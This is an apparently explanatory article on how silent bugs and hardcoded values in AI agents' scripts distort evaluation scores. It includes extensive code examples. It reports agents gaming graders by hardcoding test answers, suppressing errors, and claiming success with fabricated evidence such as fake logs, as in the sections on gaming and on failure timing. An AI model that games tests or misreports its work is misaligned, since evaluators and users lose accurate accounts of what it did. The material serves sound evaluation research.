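# Silent Bugs and Hardcoded Values in Scripts Written by AI Agents, and Their Effect on Evaluation Scores

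## What a silent bug is and how an agent's score is produced

A silent bug is a mistake that makes code give a wrong result or have no effect, without an exception, a warning or any other sign of failure. The term comes from ordinary software engineering. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), for example, examined 1,168 reported issues with Keras, a popular programming interface for building neural networks, and found 77 reproducible bugs that caused wrong behaviour with no crash, hang or error message.

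Silent bugs can also occur in scripts written by AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands) or a Python interpreter, and reads each result before making the next call. It does much of its work through short scripts that it writes during the task and often runs only once. If a script contains a silent bug, later steps that depend on its output will use a wrong number or an empty file. These bugs often involve a hardcoded value, which is a number, path, name or answer that the model typed into the script instead of having the script read it from the data, the environment or the task.

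These bugs can change an agent's test score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such scores influence decisions about release, funding and deployment.

### One attempt, from instruction to score

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of agents working on small office-style tasks. In one simple task, the agent gets a CSV file (a table stored as plain text) that lists customers. It must write a second file containing the number of customers and their unrounded average age.

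The harness is the software that sets up each task, runs the agent, records what happens and grades the result. For the customer task, it first creates a CSV file with randomised contents, then passes the instruction to the model through a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control loop around the model. Roig's scaffold offered 29 tools, allowed one tool call per round and limited each attempt to 20 rounds.

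The model then writes a message that contains a tool call, such as a Python script that opens the CSV file and averages a column. The scaffold extracts the call, runs the script and adds the output to the text that the model receives in the next round. When a command ends, it also returns an exit status, a number for which zero conventionally means success. Whether the model sees that number depends on the scaffold. The model reads the output and writes another message, and this loop continues until the model stops calling tools or hits a limit. The submission is what the model leaves behind, in this case the file with two numbers.

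The grader is the part of the harness that runs last and determines whether the attempt passed. Roig's benchmark grades only outcomes, so an agent that gives the right two numbers passes however it got them. The harness also keeps a transcript, the full record of the attempt, including its instructions, model messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who build such tests, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent can write "Your flight has been booked" at the end of its transcript even though the airline's database contains no reservation.

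The terminology is inconsistent. Anthropic uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms and calls the testing software an "evaluation harness". *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" alone for the wrapper around the model. Using "scaffold" only for the wrapper and "harness" only for the testing software avoids the confusion.

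In the simplest and most common design, one attempt yields one bit: pass or fail. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader accepts. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often repeat each task and report two further figures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds; pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

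$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

At $p = 0.75$ and $k = 3$, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. In practice $p$ is unknown, so Kirgis and colleagues estimate pass^k for each task from $n$ attempts, $c$ of them successful, as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. They then average over tasks. If an agent passes four of five attempts at a task, its pass rate on that task is 80%, its estimated pass^2 is 60%, and its estimated pass^5 is zero, whatever caused the one failure.

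### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure is visible in the output. In one of Roig's database tasks, Granite 4 Small, a 32-billion-parameter model from IBM, habitually began by querying a table called "orders", which did not exist, so the database returned an error. In its successful attempts, the model then listed the tables, found "enterprise_orders", and got a second error over a column name. It looked up the real column names and wrote a correct query, so guessing only added a few rounds.

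In a longer version of the task, the same model also guessed the values to filter by, such as "SW" for a region. The query was valid but no row matched, so the database correctly returned 0, and the model put the 0 in its answer without checking it. Both guesses were wrong hardcoded values, but a database only checks that a table exists, not that a filter value occurs in it. Treating every 0 as suspect would not help much, because Roig's benchmark randomises its data and 0 is sometimes the right answer. The agent has to query which region codes the table contains, as DeepSeek V3.1 did in 27 of 30 attempts at the shorter task.

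The model's own code can also hide an error that would otherwise stop the script. In the customer task, Llama 4 Maverick tended to assume a wrong column name, such as "age" where the file had "AGE_YRS". Python would normally stop with a traceback, a printed report of where and why the program failed. But Maverick's scripts first checked whether the column existed, or wrapped the step in a try/except block (code that catches an error and carries on), so they finished normally and wrote an average age of 0.0 or a count of 0 customers. A default or invented value that a script uses when a step fails is called a fallback value. In 21 of the 22 successful attempts that Roig sampled, the model read its file back, noticed the impossible result and corrected the code. I would not expect it to catch a fallback of 40 this way, because 40 is a plausible average age.

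 An average age of 40 looks like any other answer.

An agent can keep working for many steps after a silent failure. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which the agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, as a successful move would. The search probably found no repository, in which case the command stays in the current folder and ends with exit status zero. The agent then built the whole site in the wrong folder, and the first error message came at step 23, when the version-control program git failed to stage the files.

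Zhao and colleagues use "error" for a faulty step and "failure" for an unsuccessful final outcome. The distinction is useful because errors are routine. In their data, 71% of successful attempts included at least one error from which the agent recovered.

### Where a bug can sit

The bugs described so far were all in the agent's own scripts or queries. Bugs can also be in the scaffold, the environment (the files, machines and simulated services that the agent acts on), the task or its grader.

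*MANGO Arena* (2026), which has language models run companies in a simulated supply chain, gives a clear example of a problem in the environment. In the first round of tests, 22 of 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed, as did 8 calls to GPT-6 Luna. The environment treated each failed call as an order of zero units and logged a rule violation. Luna's calls failed because the account was limited to 20 requests per minute. If the evaluators had not counted failed calls separately, they would have reported the zero-unit orders and rule violations as the models' behaviour.

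Sometimes the same fault affects both the environment and the grader. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical-records tasks, where a tool returns a message that the request "executed successfully" whenever an agent tries to write a record. No code performs the write, and the grader uses the message as evidence. The maintainers deliberately left out the write and documented that choice, so the defect is the false message.

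A competent agent can fail because a task or its grader is flawed. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, which found that a task might ask for a script without naming a file path while the tests look for it at one particular path. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader had, among other problems, rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After fixes to such problems and a switch to a less constrained scaffold, the score was 95%. Both changes were made together, so the 53-point gain can't be cleanly split between them. Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service test: nine had policy inconsistencies, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors.

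The evaluator's code can fail silently, just like the agent's. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) includes a case in which the grader never ran, but the output looked like an ordinary result.

Some bugs arise from the interaction between a model and its scaffold. Chen and colleagues collected 255 bug reports from four agent projects in which scaffold code mishandled a particular model response. The largest group was silent errors, with 108 reports. In one, the scaffold of OpenAI's coding agent Codex compressed a long history into a summary that omitted the files the agent had already edited. The model then made a new plan and waited for the user, as if the work had not begun. In the bug discussions, users often wanted the scaffold fixed, while developers sometimes blamed the model. Evaluators face the same dispute when they decide whether to count a failure against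 the model.

### Why the score cannot settle it

Pass rates measure how often agents fail but not why, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Mingbird* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds for small models, a task that never started and a task that the agent got wrong "produce the same zero" when viewed from outside the working directory. One scaffold never called a tool in 21 of its 72 runs. Another lost 8 runs to dropped connections, but its software recorded those runs as completed.

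A wrong column name, a dropped connection and a grader that requires more decimals each add one failure to the same total, so the total doesn't show why an attempt failed. Some of these are spurious failures, meaning failed attempts that would have succeeded with a small fix unrelated to the tested ability. A pass is also ambiguous, because the grader may have accepted a wrong answer or never checked the answer.

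*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that evaluators first identify where each failure occurred, and look for the agent's reasons only once they know that the agent was at fault. In its audit of 150 failures, 16 were legitimate work that the evaluator had rejected. Finding such cases requires a transcript that continues past the submission. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because otherwise a reader can see what the agent did but not why the grader rejected it.

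### Mistake or gaming

Even when the bug is clearly in the agent's script, a hardcoded value can be an honest mistake or a way to pass the grader without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call the second case "grader gaming", where a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without fulfilling the spirit of the task. One of their examples is code with special logic for the test cases.

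The customer task shows how little the code alone reveals about a hardcoded value. In one attempt, Maverick could not get its script to work, so it proposed "a hypothetical example" of 100 customers with an average age of 35.5 and wrote those numbers into the answer file. The answer was bad, but it was hardly an attempt to fool a grader that compares it with the true values. If a script instead contained the correct average, 43.36, as a typed-in number, the agent might have copied it from its own earlier calculation, which would be sloppy and would break the script when the data changes, or from a file of expected answers, which would be gaming the grader. The line of code would be the same either way, so only the transcript can show where the number came from.

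In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 programming problems along with some of the test cases. They classed hardcoded test answers as reward hacking, the usual term for raising a measured score against the intent of the task. They put code that solved small inputs properly but returned a fixed value for large ones in a grey area of "heuristic solutions", and classed honest attempts that failed as merely incorrect. An AI judge based on GPT-5 handled most clear cases well, but flagged one legitimate solution because the code contained an adjustable parameter.

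Nine of the problems had faulty tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Some of these problems were practically impossible to pass without hardcoding answers or changing the tests. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine, compared with 0.7% of the 145 sound problems. Nine is a small sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a high rate of hardcoding can result from broken tasks as well as from a model's inclination to cheat.

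*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) infers intent from written reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them, and from repeated use of the same trick. The reasoning is good evidence where it exists, but repetition seems weaker, because a model that had misunderstood the rules would also repeat the trick. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models often wrote nothing about the prohibited action beforehand, and when asked later they often described it as allowed, possibly out of genuine misunderstanding. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

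Classifying what an agent did is more workable than deciding what it intended. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) classifies an agent as reward hacking if it opens the test file and writes code to return the exact outputs expected there, or if it special-cases a worked example from the problem statement. An agent that only reads the test file has not hacked the reward. An evaluator can apply rules like these by tracing where a value came from.

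## The ways an agent's script fails without an error message

Python and the shell print an error when they cannot carry out an instruction. A silent bug produces no error because the instruction runs, but it is the wrong instruction for the task. This happens in agents' scripts in at least six ways. The code samples below are illustrations unless the text names a source.

### Hardcoded ranges and limits

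Take a constructed example. An agent has to report the average value of the records in a file. The file holds 1,200 records, and the agent writes this:

```python
total = 0
for i in range(1000):
    total += records[i]["value"]
print(total / 1000)
```

The first 1,000 records average 50 and the other 200 average 80. The script prints 50.0, but the correct answer is

$$\frac{1000\times 50+200\times 80}{1200}=55.0.$$

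Python raises no error because records 0 to 999 all exist. If the file had only 900 records, the loop would have stopped with an IndexError. The loop therefore raises an error when its range is too long, but not when it is too short. A slice raises no error in either case. For example, `sum(values[:1000]) / 1000` also runs on 900 values, but still divides their sum by 1,000.

Whether the bug costs the agent the task depends on the grader. The reported 50.0 is 9.1% too low. A grader with a 1% tolerance accepts answers from 54.45 to 55.55 and fails the attempt. One with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from 49.5 to 60.5 and passes it. The error equals the share of records that the script skipped, multiplied by the difference between the two averages:

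$$55-50=\frac{200}{1200}\times(80-50).$$

The same loop would barely change the average if the skipped records resembled the rest, as they would in a file in random order. But many files are sorted by date, size or region, so the last records can be quite different from the first. If the task asked for the total rather than the average, the script would give 50,000 instead of 66,000, which is 24% too low, and both graders would fail it.

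The easiest way to avoid a wrong hardcoded limit is to loop over everything with `for record in records`. If the script does need a limit, it can compare the number of records it processed with the number available. When the number available is unknown, as it sometimes is with data from a web service, a count that exactly equals the limit is a warning sign. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) simulated an agent's file search and cut every result list at 50 files. Of 500 lists, 136 reached the cap. That cap was deliberate and the paper counted how often it applied, but a throwaway script containing `[:50]` keeps no such count.

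A hardcoded range can cut off an agent's data, though there does not seem to be a published transcript of this happening. The closest match is a worked example in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which describes a method for improving agents by having a model write down lessons from earlier attempts. The paper tests the method on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write Python to operate simulated apps such as Spotify. The example appears in the prompt for the model that diagnoses failures. In it, an agent has to count playlists, which arrive in pages, and loops over them with `for i in range(10)`. The code runs without an error but returns 10 playlists instead of the 23 in the test's answer. The example's diagnosis is that the agent set a fixed upper bound to avoid an infinite loop.

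This example is teaching material, not an identified run. Its numbers fit only if every page holds exactly one playlist, which also suggests they were made up. Still, the standard AppWorld instructions reproduced in the same work tell agents to go through all the pages, so the mistake was probably familiar. The recommended fix is a `while True` loop that ends when a page comes back empty, but this removes a reasonable protection against infinite loops. A high cap that raises an error when reached would keep that protection and make the failure visible.

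In one run from *APEX-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering work, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote a script to find low-stock products and send an alert. The script passed five of seven tests, but it reported three low-stock products when there were six. Either a cut-off list or a wrong stock threshold could explain the shortfall.

The other run comes from *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, in which Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 243 failed attempts by hand. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's task was to enable the astronomy library Astropy to write tables with extra header rows. It changed the code that writes tables but not the code that reads them, which expects the data to start at a fixed line. When the library read such a table back, it tried to parse the new header text as numbers and crashed. In this case the hardcoded line number was already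 in the library, and the bug produced no error until someone read the file.

### Wrong paths and working directories

A script that tries to read from the wrong path usually stops, because the file is not there. Writing is different, since `open("results.csv", "w")` creates the file in whatever folder the script happens to run in. Searching for files by pattern is also silent:

```python
files = glob.glob("data/*.csv")   # an empty list if the folder is elsewhere
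for f in files:
    load(f)
```

A script that looks for files in the wrong folder can get an empty list instead of an error. The loop over the files then runs zero times, and the script continues. Printing `len(files)` and the folder's absolute path would expose the problem.

In the Terminal-Bench run where an agent built a website in the wrong folder, the model was GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues print the command that it ran at step 2:

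```bash
REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"
```

Each part of the line probably succeeded, although the `cd` is described as failing silently. If `find` locates no `.git` folder, which marks a repository, `dirname` turns the empty result into `.`, the shell's name for the current folder. The command then becomes `cd .`, which succeeds.

At step 6 the agent ran two git commands to set up a branch and again saw no output. Git normally reports a missing repository when a branch command runs outside one, as it did at step 23 when the agent ran `git add -A`, so either something suppressed the message or the published excerpt leaves it out. A suitable check right after step 2 would have been `git rev-parse --show-toplevel`, which prints the repository's location or exits with an error.

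A check is worth little if it uses the same wrong path as the script. In another run from Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create the folder `/srv/shared` with certain access rules. Its first command used `sudo`, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights, and the shell printed `sudo: not found`. Gemini concluded that it lacked permission. It then ran this:

```bash
mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research
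```

The same message came back. The shell runs the part after `&&` only if the part before it succeeded, so the message was evidence that `mkdir` had worked. Gemini took it to mean that `mkdir` had failed, so it built the folder in its home directory instead, set the access rules there, and inspected them. The rules were correct, but the folder was in the wrong place. To catch this, the check has to take the path from the task's instructions, not from the script.

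The scaffold can also undo a correct change of folder. Jiang and colleagues used mini-SWE-agent, which runs every command as a separate process. In such a scaffold, a `cd` on its own returns exit status zero but has no effect on the next command. The agent has to put both commands on one line, as in `cd repo && pytest`.

Whether some path errors cause a visible failure depends on the surrounding code. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where developers blamed a fault on AI-written code. In one case, ChatGPT wrote `executeShellCommand("./ifdev")` when the command should have been `ifdev`. The extra `./` makes the shell look for the command only in the current folder. The shell reports an error if the command isn't there, but a program that ignores the exit status and the error text will continue even though the command never ran.

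### Commands that return exit status zero but change nothing

The text editor `sed` replaces one pattern with another, and agents often use it to change code:

```bash
sed -i 's/timeout = 30/timeout = 60/' config.py
```

If a `sed` command searches for `timeout = 30` but the file contains `timeout=30`, the pattern does not match and the file stays unchanged. `sed` still exits with status zero because it processed the file without an error. Unlike `sed`, `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, so its exit status shows whether the pattern was found.

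A silent failure misled GPT-5 while it was working on scikit-learn-13135, a bug in a machine-learning library. The library sorts numbers into bins, and the bin edges could come out in the wrong order. According to Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5 found the cause and chose the right fix, which was to sort the cluster centres used to compute the edges. But the line breaks and spacing in its `sed` command did not match the file, so the command did not insert the fix. The scaffold still showed a return code of 0 and empty output. When GPT-5 reran its test and saw the same failure, it concluded that sorting the centres was not enough and sorted the final edges instead.

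The damage goes beyond one missing edit. The test result looked like evidence against a correct idea, although the test had never run with that idea in place. Showing the exit status to the model did not help either, and may have made the false conclusion more convincing. `git diff` would have exposed the bug, because it prints the lines that have changed and would have printed none. Outside a repository, a script can search for the new text and stop if it is missing:

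```bash
grep -q 'timeout = 60' config.py || exit 1
```

Python's `text.replace(old, new)` behaves like `sed`: if `old` does not occur, it returns the text unchanged.

A pipeline, which feeds the output of one command into another, can hide a real failure in a similar way:

```bash
pytest tests/ | tail -5 && git commit -am "fix"
```

If a script pipes test output through `tail -5` to show only the last five lines, and commits if the pipeline succeeds, the commit goes ahead even when tests fail. By default, a pipeline's exit status is that of its last command, and `tail` succeeds whether or not the tests pass. Agents have a good reason to shorten output this way, since long output uses up the model's context. `set -o pipefail` makes the pipeline return a failure if any command in it fails.

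### Caught exceptions followed by fallback values

Llama 4 Maverick's average age of 0.0 was easy to notice because it was impossible. A fallback value is harder to spot when it applies to single records and disappears into a total:

```python
def price(row):
    try:
        return float(row["price"])
    except ValueError:
        return 0.0

total = sum(price(r) for r in rows)
```

Suppose three rows contain the prices "80.00", "95.00" and "1,250.00". Python's `float` does not accept the comma, so the third price becomes 0.0 and the total is 175 instead of 1,425. Only prices of 1,000 or more contain a comma, so the script loses the rows that contribute most to the total. Nothing appears on the screen because the `except` line lets the script continue after the error.

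Libraries offer the same behaviour as an option. In pandas, the usual Python library for tables, `pd.to_numeric(column, errors="coerce")` turns unreadable entries into missing values, which `mean()` then skips. The true average of the three prices is 475, but the fallback of 0.0 gives 58.33 and `coerce` gives 87.50, both of which look like ordinary prices.

Such code is often a response to an earlier crash. Tufano and colleagues describe a conversation in which a developer reported the error `firstBatch.items is not iterable`, and the assistant proposed checking that `items` exists and is a list before proceeding. The error message alone does not show why the list was missing. If some batches are legitimately empty, the check is a proper repair, but if an earlier request failed, it could cause the script to omit data without reporting an error.

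Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, studied 547 safety failures that users of AI coding tools had reported on GitHub. They found that agents that could not complete a task often suppressed errors or claimed success instead of stopping. One of their categories, fabrication, covers forged evidence such as fake terminal logs and made-up data fields. They use the term to describe observable output, not intent. People tend to report incidents that hurt them, so these reports are better evidence that the behaviour exists than of how often it occurs in throwaway scripts.

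Counting the fallbacks makes these failures visible. A script that prints "1 of 3 prices unreadable: 1,250.00" gives the model the information it needs to fix the problem. It also helps to catch only the error the script expects, and to leave a failed value marked as missing until someone decides what to do with it.

### Filters that match nothing, and joins that drop or multiply rows

A filter that matches no row returns an empty table, much as the database returned 0 for Granite's guessed region code:

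```python
us = df[df["country"] == "United States"]
print(us["sales"].sum())    # prints 0 if the column says "USA"
```

In pandas, the sum and count of no rows are both 0, which can look like a valid result. The average is `nan` ("not a number"), which at least looks wrong. An agent that computes a total therefore gets less warning than one that computes an average.

A filter that matches too much is harder to notice, because the result is neither empty nor zero. In one attempt Roig describes, Llama 4 Maverick had to add up orders for certain regions. Its script selected more regions than the task named, so it wrote a wrong total. Jiang and colleagues give an example of an overly broad condition, which Claude wrote while fixing a fault in which Astropy converted a small floating-point type to a larger one. Claude's code converted everything to floating point except types that were already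 floating-point or complex. This fixed the reported fault, but it also converted arrays of true/false values, which nobody had mentioned. The developers' own fix converts only integers.

A keyword search for files is also a filter. In the simulated search by Petrova and colleagues, the results omitted the needed file in 221 of 500 tasks. One such file was Django's `global_settings.py`, whose path shared no words with the bug report. If the results contain other files, the search still looks successful.

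To check a filter, a script can print how many rows each value has before filtering and how many rows remain afterwards. In the sales example, the line "USA: 412" would immediately show that the data records the country as "USA".

Joins combine two tables by matching rows. They can lose rows:

```python
merged = revenue.merge(costs, on="year")
```

By default, pandas performs an inner join, which keeps only the years that occur in both tables. If `costs` has no entry for 2019, that year is dropped from the result. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) documents a data-analysis agent that lost a year this way. The join succeeded, and nothing in the output showed that a year was missing.

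The opposite error occurs when a script merges tables without specifying which rows to match. In another case from Yan and colleagues, an agent had to place two Top-5 rankings side by side. It merged them without a matching condition, so it paired every entry in the first list with every entry in the second and produced $5\times5=25$ rows. The table was well formed, with sensible names in every column, but most rows paired entries of different rank. If a later step had added up a column, it would have counted each value five times. Pairing the entries by rank gives the five rows the task required.

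Repeated keys also multiply rows. If one customer appears twice in one table and three times in the other, the join produces six rows for that customer. A left join keeps all rows of the first table, so swapping the tables changes which one keeps its unmatched rows. Al Hasan and Biswas list swapped arguments to pandas' merge function among the errors known from earlier research.

Comparing row counts before and after a join catches most of these errors, but it misses a join that drops two rows and duplicates two others, because the total stays the same. Comparing the keys is safer. In pandas, `validate="one_to_one"` raises an error if a key repeats, and `how="outer", indicator=True` keeps unmatched rows and labels them.

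### Constants tied to one platform or library version

A value can be right where the agent works and wrong elsewhere:

```python
name = path.split("/")[-1]
```

A script may use `path.split("/")[-1]` to get the file name at the end of a path. This works on Linux, but on Windows, where paths usually contain backslashes, it may return the whole path. The whole path is still a valid string, so Python raises no error. `os.path.basename(path)` avoids this problem because it follows the path rules of the system the script runs on.

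The documented case is pylint-4661. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, had to move its stored data to a folder that follows a Linux convention called the XDG Base Directory specification. In one of its three attempts, GPT-5 first looked for an environment variable and otherwise used a path that it built by hand:

```python
PYLINT_HOME = os.path.join(USER_HOME, ".local", "share", "pylint")
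```

The developers' fix was `appdirs.user_cache_dir("pylint")`, which uses a small library to find the correct folder on each operating system. Jiang and colleagues class GPT-5's version as hardcoding and expect it to fail on other systems. That may be too strong, because Python would usually create the folder, and the data would sit in an unusual place without any error. Portability also probably doesn't explain the failed test, because the two versions use different folders even on Linux. The specification puts data in `~/.local/share`, which GPT-5 chose, and caches in `~/.cache`, which the developers chose.

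The same number can also mean different things in different libraries. In a conversation that Tufano and colleagues examined, the assistant wrote `keyboard.is_pressed(20)` to detect the Caps Lock key. The number 20 is the usual code for Caps Lock on Windows, but in the `keyboard` library it stands for the letter T. The call is valid and returns true or false, but it checks whether T is pressed instead of Caps Lock.

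Default settings that change between library versions cause similar trouble. A script that builds a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, without specifying the number of trees gets 10 trees in scikit-learn 0.21 and 100 in version 0.22. An agent that copies the accuracy from its own run into the script as the expected value ties that value to the version it used.

Some misplaced constants do cause a visible error. Tufano and colleagues found a commit in which Copilot had updated the encryption library OpenSSL from version 3.5.1 to 3.5.2 and replaced the file's checksum, a code computed from its contents, with an invented one. The script would have downloaded the right file and then rejected it because the checksums did not match. When an agent invents a folder name or key code, the script has nothing to check it against, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

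Agents rarely see these bugs because they write and test their code on a single machine. If the grader uses the same machine, the hardcoded value doesn't lower the score. Exposing it requires running the finished code somewhere else, with a different user name, home folder or library version.

### What the agent sees when it writes the script

These mistakes are easy to make because an agent usually knows the data only from the text its tools have returned, which is often a small sample. Agents commonly start by printing the first five rows of a table. In the 1,200-record example, those rows would show values near 50 and none near 80. Choosing five rows at random would not help much. If 5% of the rows have an unusual format, the sample would contain none of them with a probability of $0.95^5$, or about 77%.

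A preview of a column can show that a value is present but not that it is absent, and Yan and colleagues base one of their runtime checks on this difference. If a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", a filter for "United States" must be wrong. If the two names come from a preview, "United States" may still occur further down, so there is no basis for rejecting the filter.

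The same problem occurs without any script. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps through the screen, includes a task to find the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart and add up their prices. The correct total is 3,118.98, but every total the agents reported was lower, with answers clustered at values such as 1,698.98 and 2,868.98. This is consistent with the agents having stopped scrolling before the end of the cart.

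A script can also fail when a model adjusts it to fit each new example. In one case collected by Tufano and colleagues, a developer used ChatGPT to extract data from photographed receipts. Each time a receipt had a new line format, the model patched its search pattern to cover it. The pattern fitted the receipts seen so far, but the later patches introduced new errors.

Truncation makes the sample smaller still. Scaffolds and tools shorten long outputs to save space in the model's context, so the agent has to ask for the rest. Petrova and colleagues looked at logs from a program that passes data from services such as project trackers to coding agents. Some types of request often exceeded a limit of 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), including 37% of the calls that listed large work items. No agent in the logs ever asked for the second part of a shortened response. The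 logs come from a single deployment, and this count leaves out agents that ran a narrower search instead. An agent that neither asks for the rest nor narrows its search will write its script for the part it has seen.

In a further test of whether the order of the visible text matters, five models received a bug report and had to pick the right file from a list. When the right file was at the top of the list more often, accuracy changed by less than three percentage points, with no consistent direction. The models could find what they needed anywhere in the visible text, so the harm comes from what the truncation removes.

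When an agent copies data from the screen into its script, any data missing from the screen is also missing from the script. In one of Roig's transcripts, Llama 4 Maverick tried to paste a huge CSV file into its Python code instead of having the code open the file. It lost coherence and generated text endlessly, which made the failure obvious. If it had pasted a shortened copy, the script could have finished and returned a total for only the pasted rows.

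An agent can also wrongly assume that a command had its intended effect because it printed nothing. Empty output normally means success on the command line, where `cd`, `cp`, `mkdir` and `git add` all print nothing when they work. A model that relies on this convention is right most of the time, and treating every silent command as a failure would waste many steps. But a `sed` command that finds no match and a `cd` into the current folder also print nothing. An agent can catch these failures by following an important command with one that prints the state it should have changed. After step 2 of the website run, `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have returned `/app`, the folder the agent was trying to leave.

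## How common silent failures are and how late they show

No one seems to have published a count of how often agents' scripts contain a wrong hardcoded value. The available studies count a broader category, runs that end with a wrong result and no visible failure. A hardcoded limit can cause such a run, but so can the wrong input file or a misread question.

### How often a wrong result looks normal

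Yan and colleagues audited the failures of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results. They ran it with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those runs (69.8%) it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. In 84 runs it delivered nothing.

The audit gives each silent error one main category. Scope or selection errors were the most common and affected 17.6% of all delivered results. Wrong transformations, which probably include bad merges and joins, affected 12.4%. Wrong calculations, wrong output and fabricated or unsupported data together affected 11.8%. The paper does not explain who assigned the categories or how often two people agreed on them, so the split is less certain than the total. The total leaves out wrong answers that earned partial credit.

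Yan and colleagues tested six existing agents, and DS-STAR had the lowest combined rate of silent errors and missing answers, at 46.4% of tasks. The highest rate was 83.0%.

Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, made such errors too. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026), it wrote Python programs to answer 30 questions from the data of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, answering each question three times under each of four conditions. When the model had only the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, 46 of the 71 programs that ran gave a wrong answer (64.8%). When it also had a description of the dataset's categories and codes, 23 of 69 did (33.3%). Most of the improvement came from selecting the right data, as wrong filters fell from 39 cases to 4.

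In the other two conditions, the model also got up to three attempts if a program crashed or printed malformed output. In one condition it saw the error message before retrying, and in the other it just received the original request again. It got 69 of 90 answers correct in each condition, up from 46 with a single attempt. The error messages covered only crashes and malformed output. With them, all 90 programs eventually ran, but 21 still gave a wrong answer.

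Some apparent silent errors are the evaluator's fault. In the first version of Necula's experiment, the grader required particular forms for ranking labels and units, but the instructions did not specify them. With those instructions, the condition with error messages scored 48 correct answers instead of 69.

### From the first error to the first visible sign

Zhao and colleagues measured how long a failure stays hidden. They studied 1,184 failed runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, with seven models and three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run and settled the final ones. They marked three points:

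- The decisive error is the step that, in hindsight, determined the failure. Half of the failed runs had reached it by step 7.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course. The median was about step 12.
- The first visible sign is the first output that shows something is wrong. Where a sign appeared at all, the median was about step 16.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In the run where GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder, the three points came at steps 2, 6 and 23.

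The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, so the medians do not mean that an agent typically has five steps to correct itself. There was no gap in 39% of runs, while in 239 runs (20%) it lasted more than ten steps. Every failed run has a lock-in point by definition, because the agent never recovered, but a different next step might still have saved the run.

Visible error signals appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. However, agents acted on at least one signal before lock-in in only 37% of failed runs, compared with 92% of successful ones. Some of this gap may come from task difficulty, since a signal is easier to act on when the task is easy.

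Successful runs recovered in a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts at recovery took 12. After lock-in, only 18% of failed runs ended promptly. In 24%, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 steps. In another 28%, it mostly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome.

Agents also turned visible failures into silent ones by claiming success with made-up evidence. This happened in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after lock-in. An evaluator who reads only the final message of such a run would think the task was finished.

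An error can affect more later answers when an agent keeps its variables in memory and reuses them. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 long data-analysis sessions averaging 33 requests each. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a session to the last. The coding agent Codex then classified 3,207 wrong answers by cause. People who classified 200 of them without seeing its labels agreed with it on 81.5%. Depending on the model, 52% to 69% of the wrong answers came from mishandling earlier work. In the largest group of these, the current step was correct but used a wrong result from an earlier request.

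Xu and colleagues also restarted the Python environment once during each session. Accuracy rose slightly in sessions that went badly without a restart and fell sharply in sessions that went well without one. They suggest that a restart clears corrupted variables. But because they grouped the sessions by their accuracy without a restart, ordinary variation between runs would also raise accuracy in the bad sessions and lower it in the good ones.

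### How rarely agents notice their earlier errors

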